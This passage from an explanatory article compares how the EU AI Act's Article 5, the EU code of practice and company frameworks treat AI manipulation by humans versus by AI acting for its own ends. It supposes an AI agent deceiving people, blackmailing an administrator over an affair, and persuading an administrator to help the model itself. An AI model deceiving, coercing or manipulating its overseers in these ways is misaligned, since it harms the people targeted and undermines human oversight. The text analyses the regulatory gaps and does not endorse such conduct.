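European law is broader in one respect. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the technique's objective or only its effect, and according to the Act's preamble, the provider or user need not have intended the harm. It could apply to a company whose agent deceived people for a purpose nobody at the company chose. A court would still have to decide whether a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative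 or deceptive when only the agent had that purpose.

Article 5 fits coercion less well because it requires that the technique impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and a blackmailed administrator may fully understand the choice. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but having an affair that could be used for blackmail wouldn't normally count as such a vulnerability.

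The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies with the most advanced models must assess. The definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It refers to models enabling this distortion, which suggests that a human is using the model to manipulate others. Misaligned systems come under loss of control, another of the four risks.

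| Rule | Human misuse | An AI acting for its own ends |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Yes | No, but a separate threshold covers loss of control |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Persuasion is no longer tracked | Partly, through autonomy and safeguards research |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Yes | Possibly for deception, doubtfully for threats |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Mainly under loss of control |

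Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, so OpenAI has committed to assessing manipulation for the European market even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. A company could use the same manipulation tests to assess both misuse by criminals and manipulation by the model for its own ends, since a model that can persuade an administrator to help a criminal can also persuade one to help the model.
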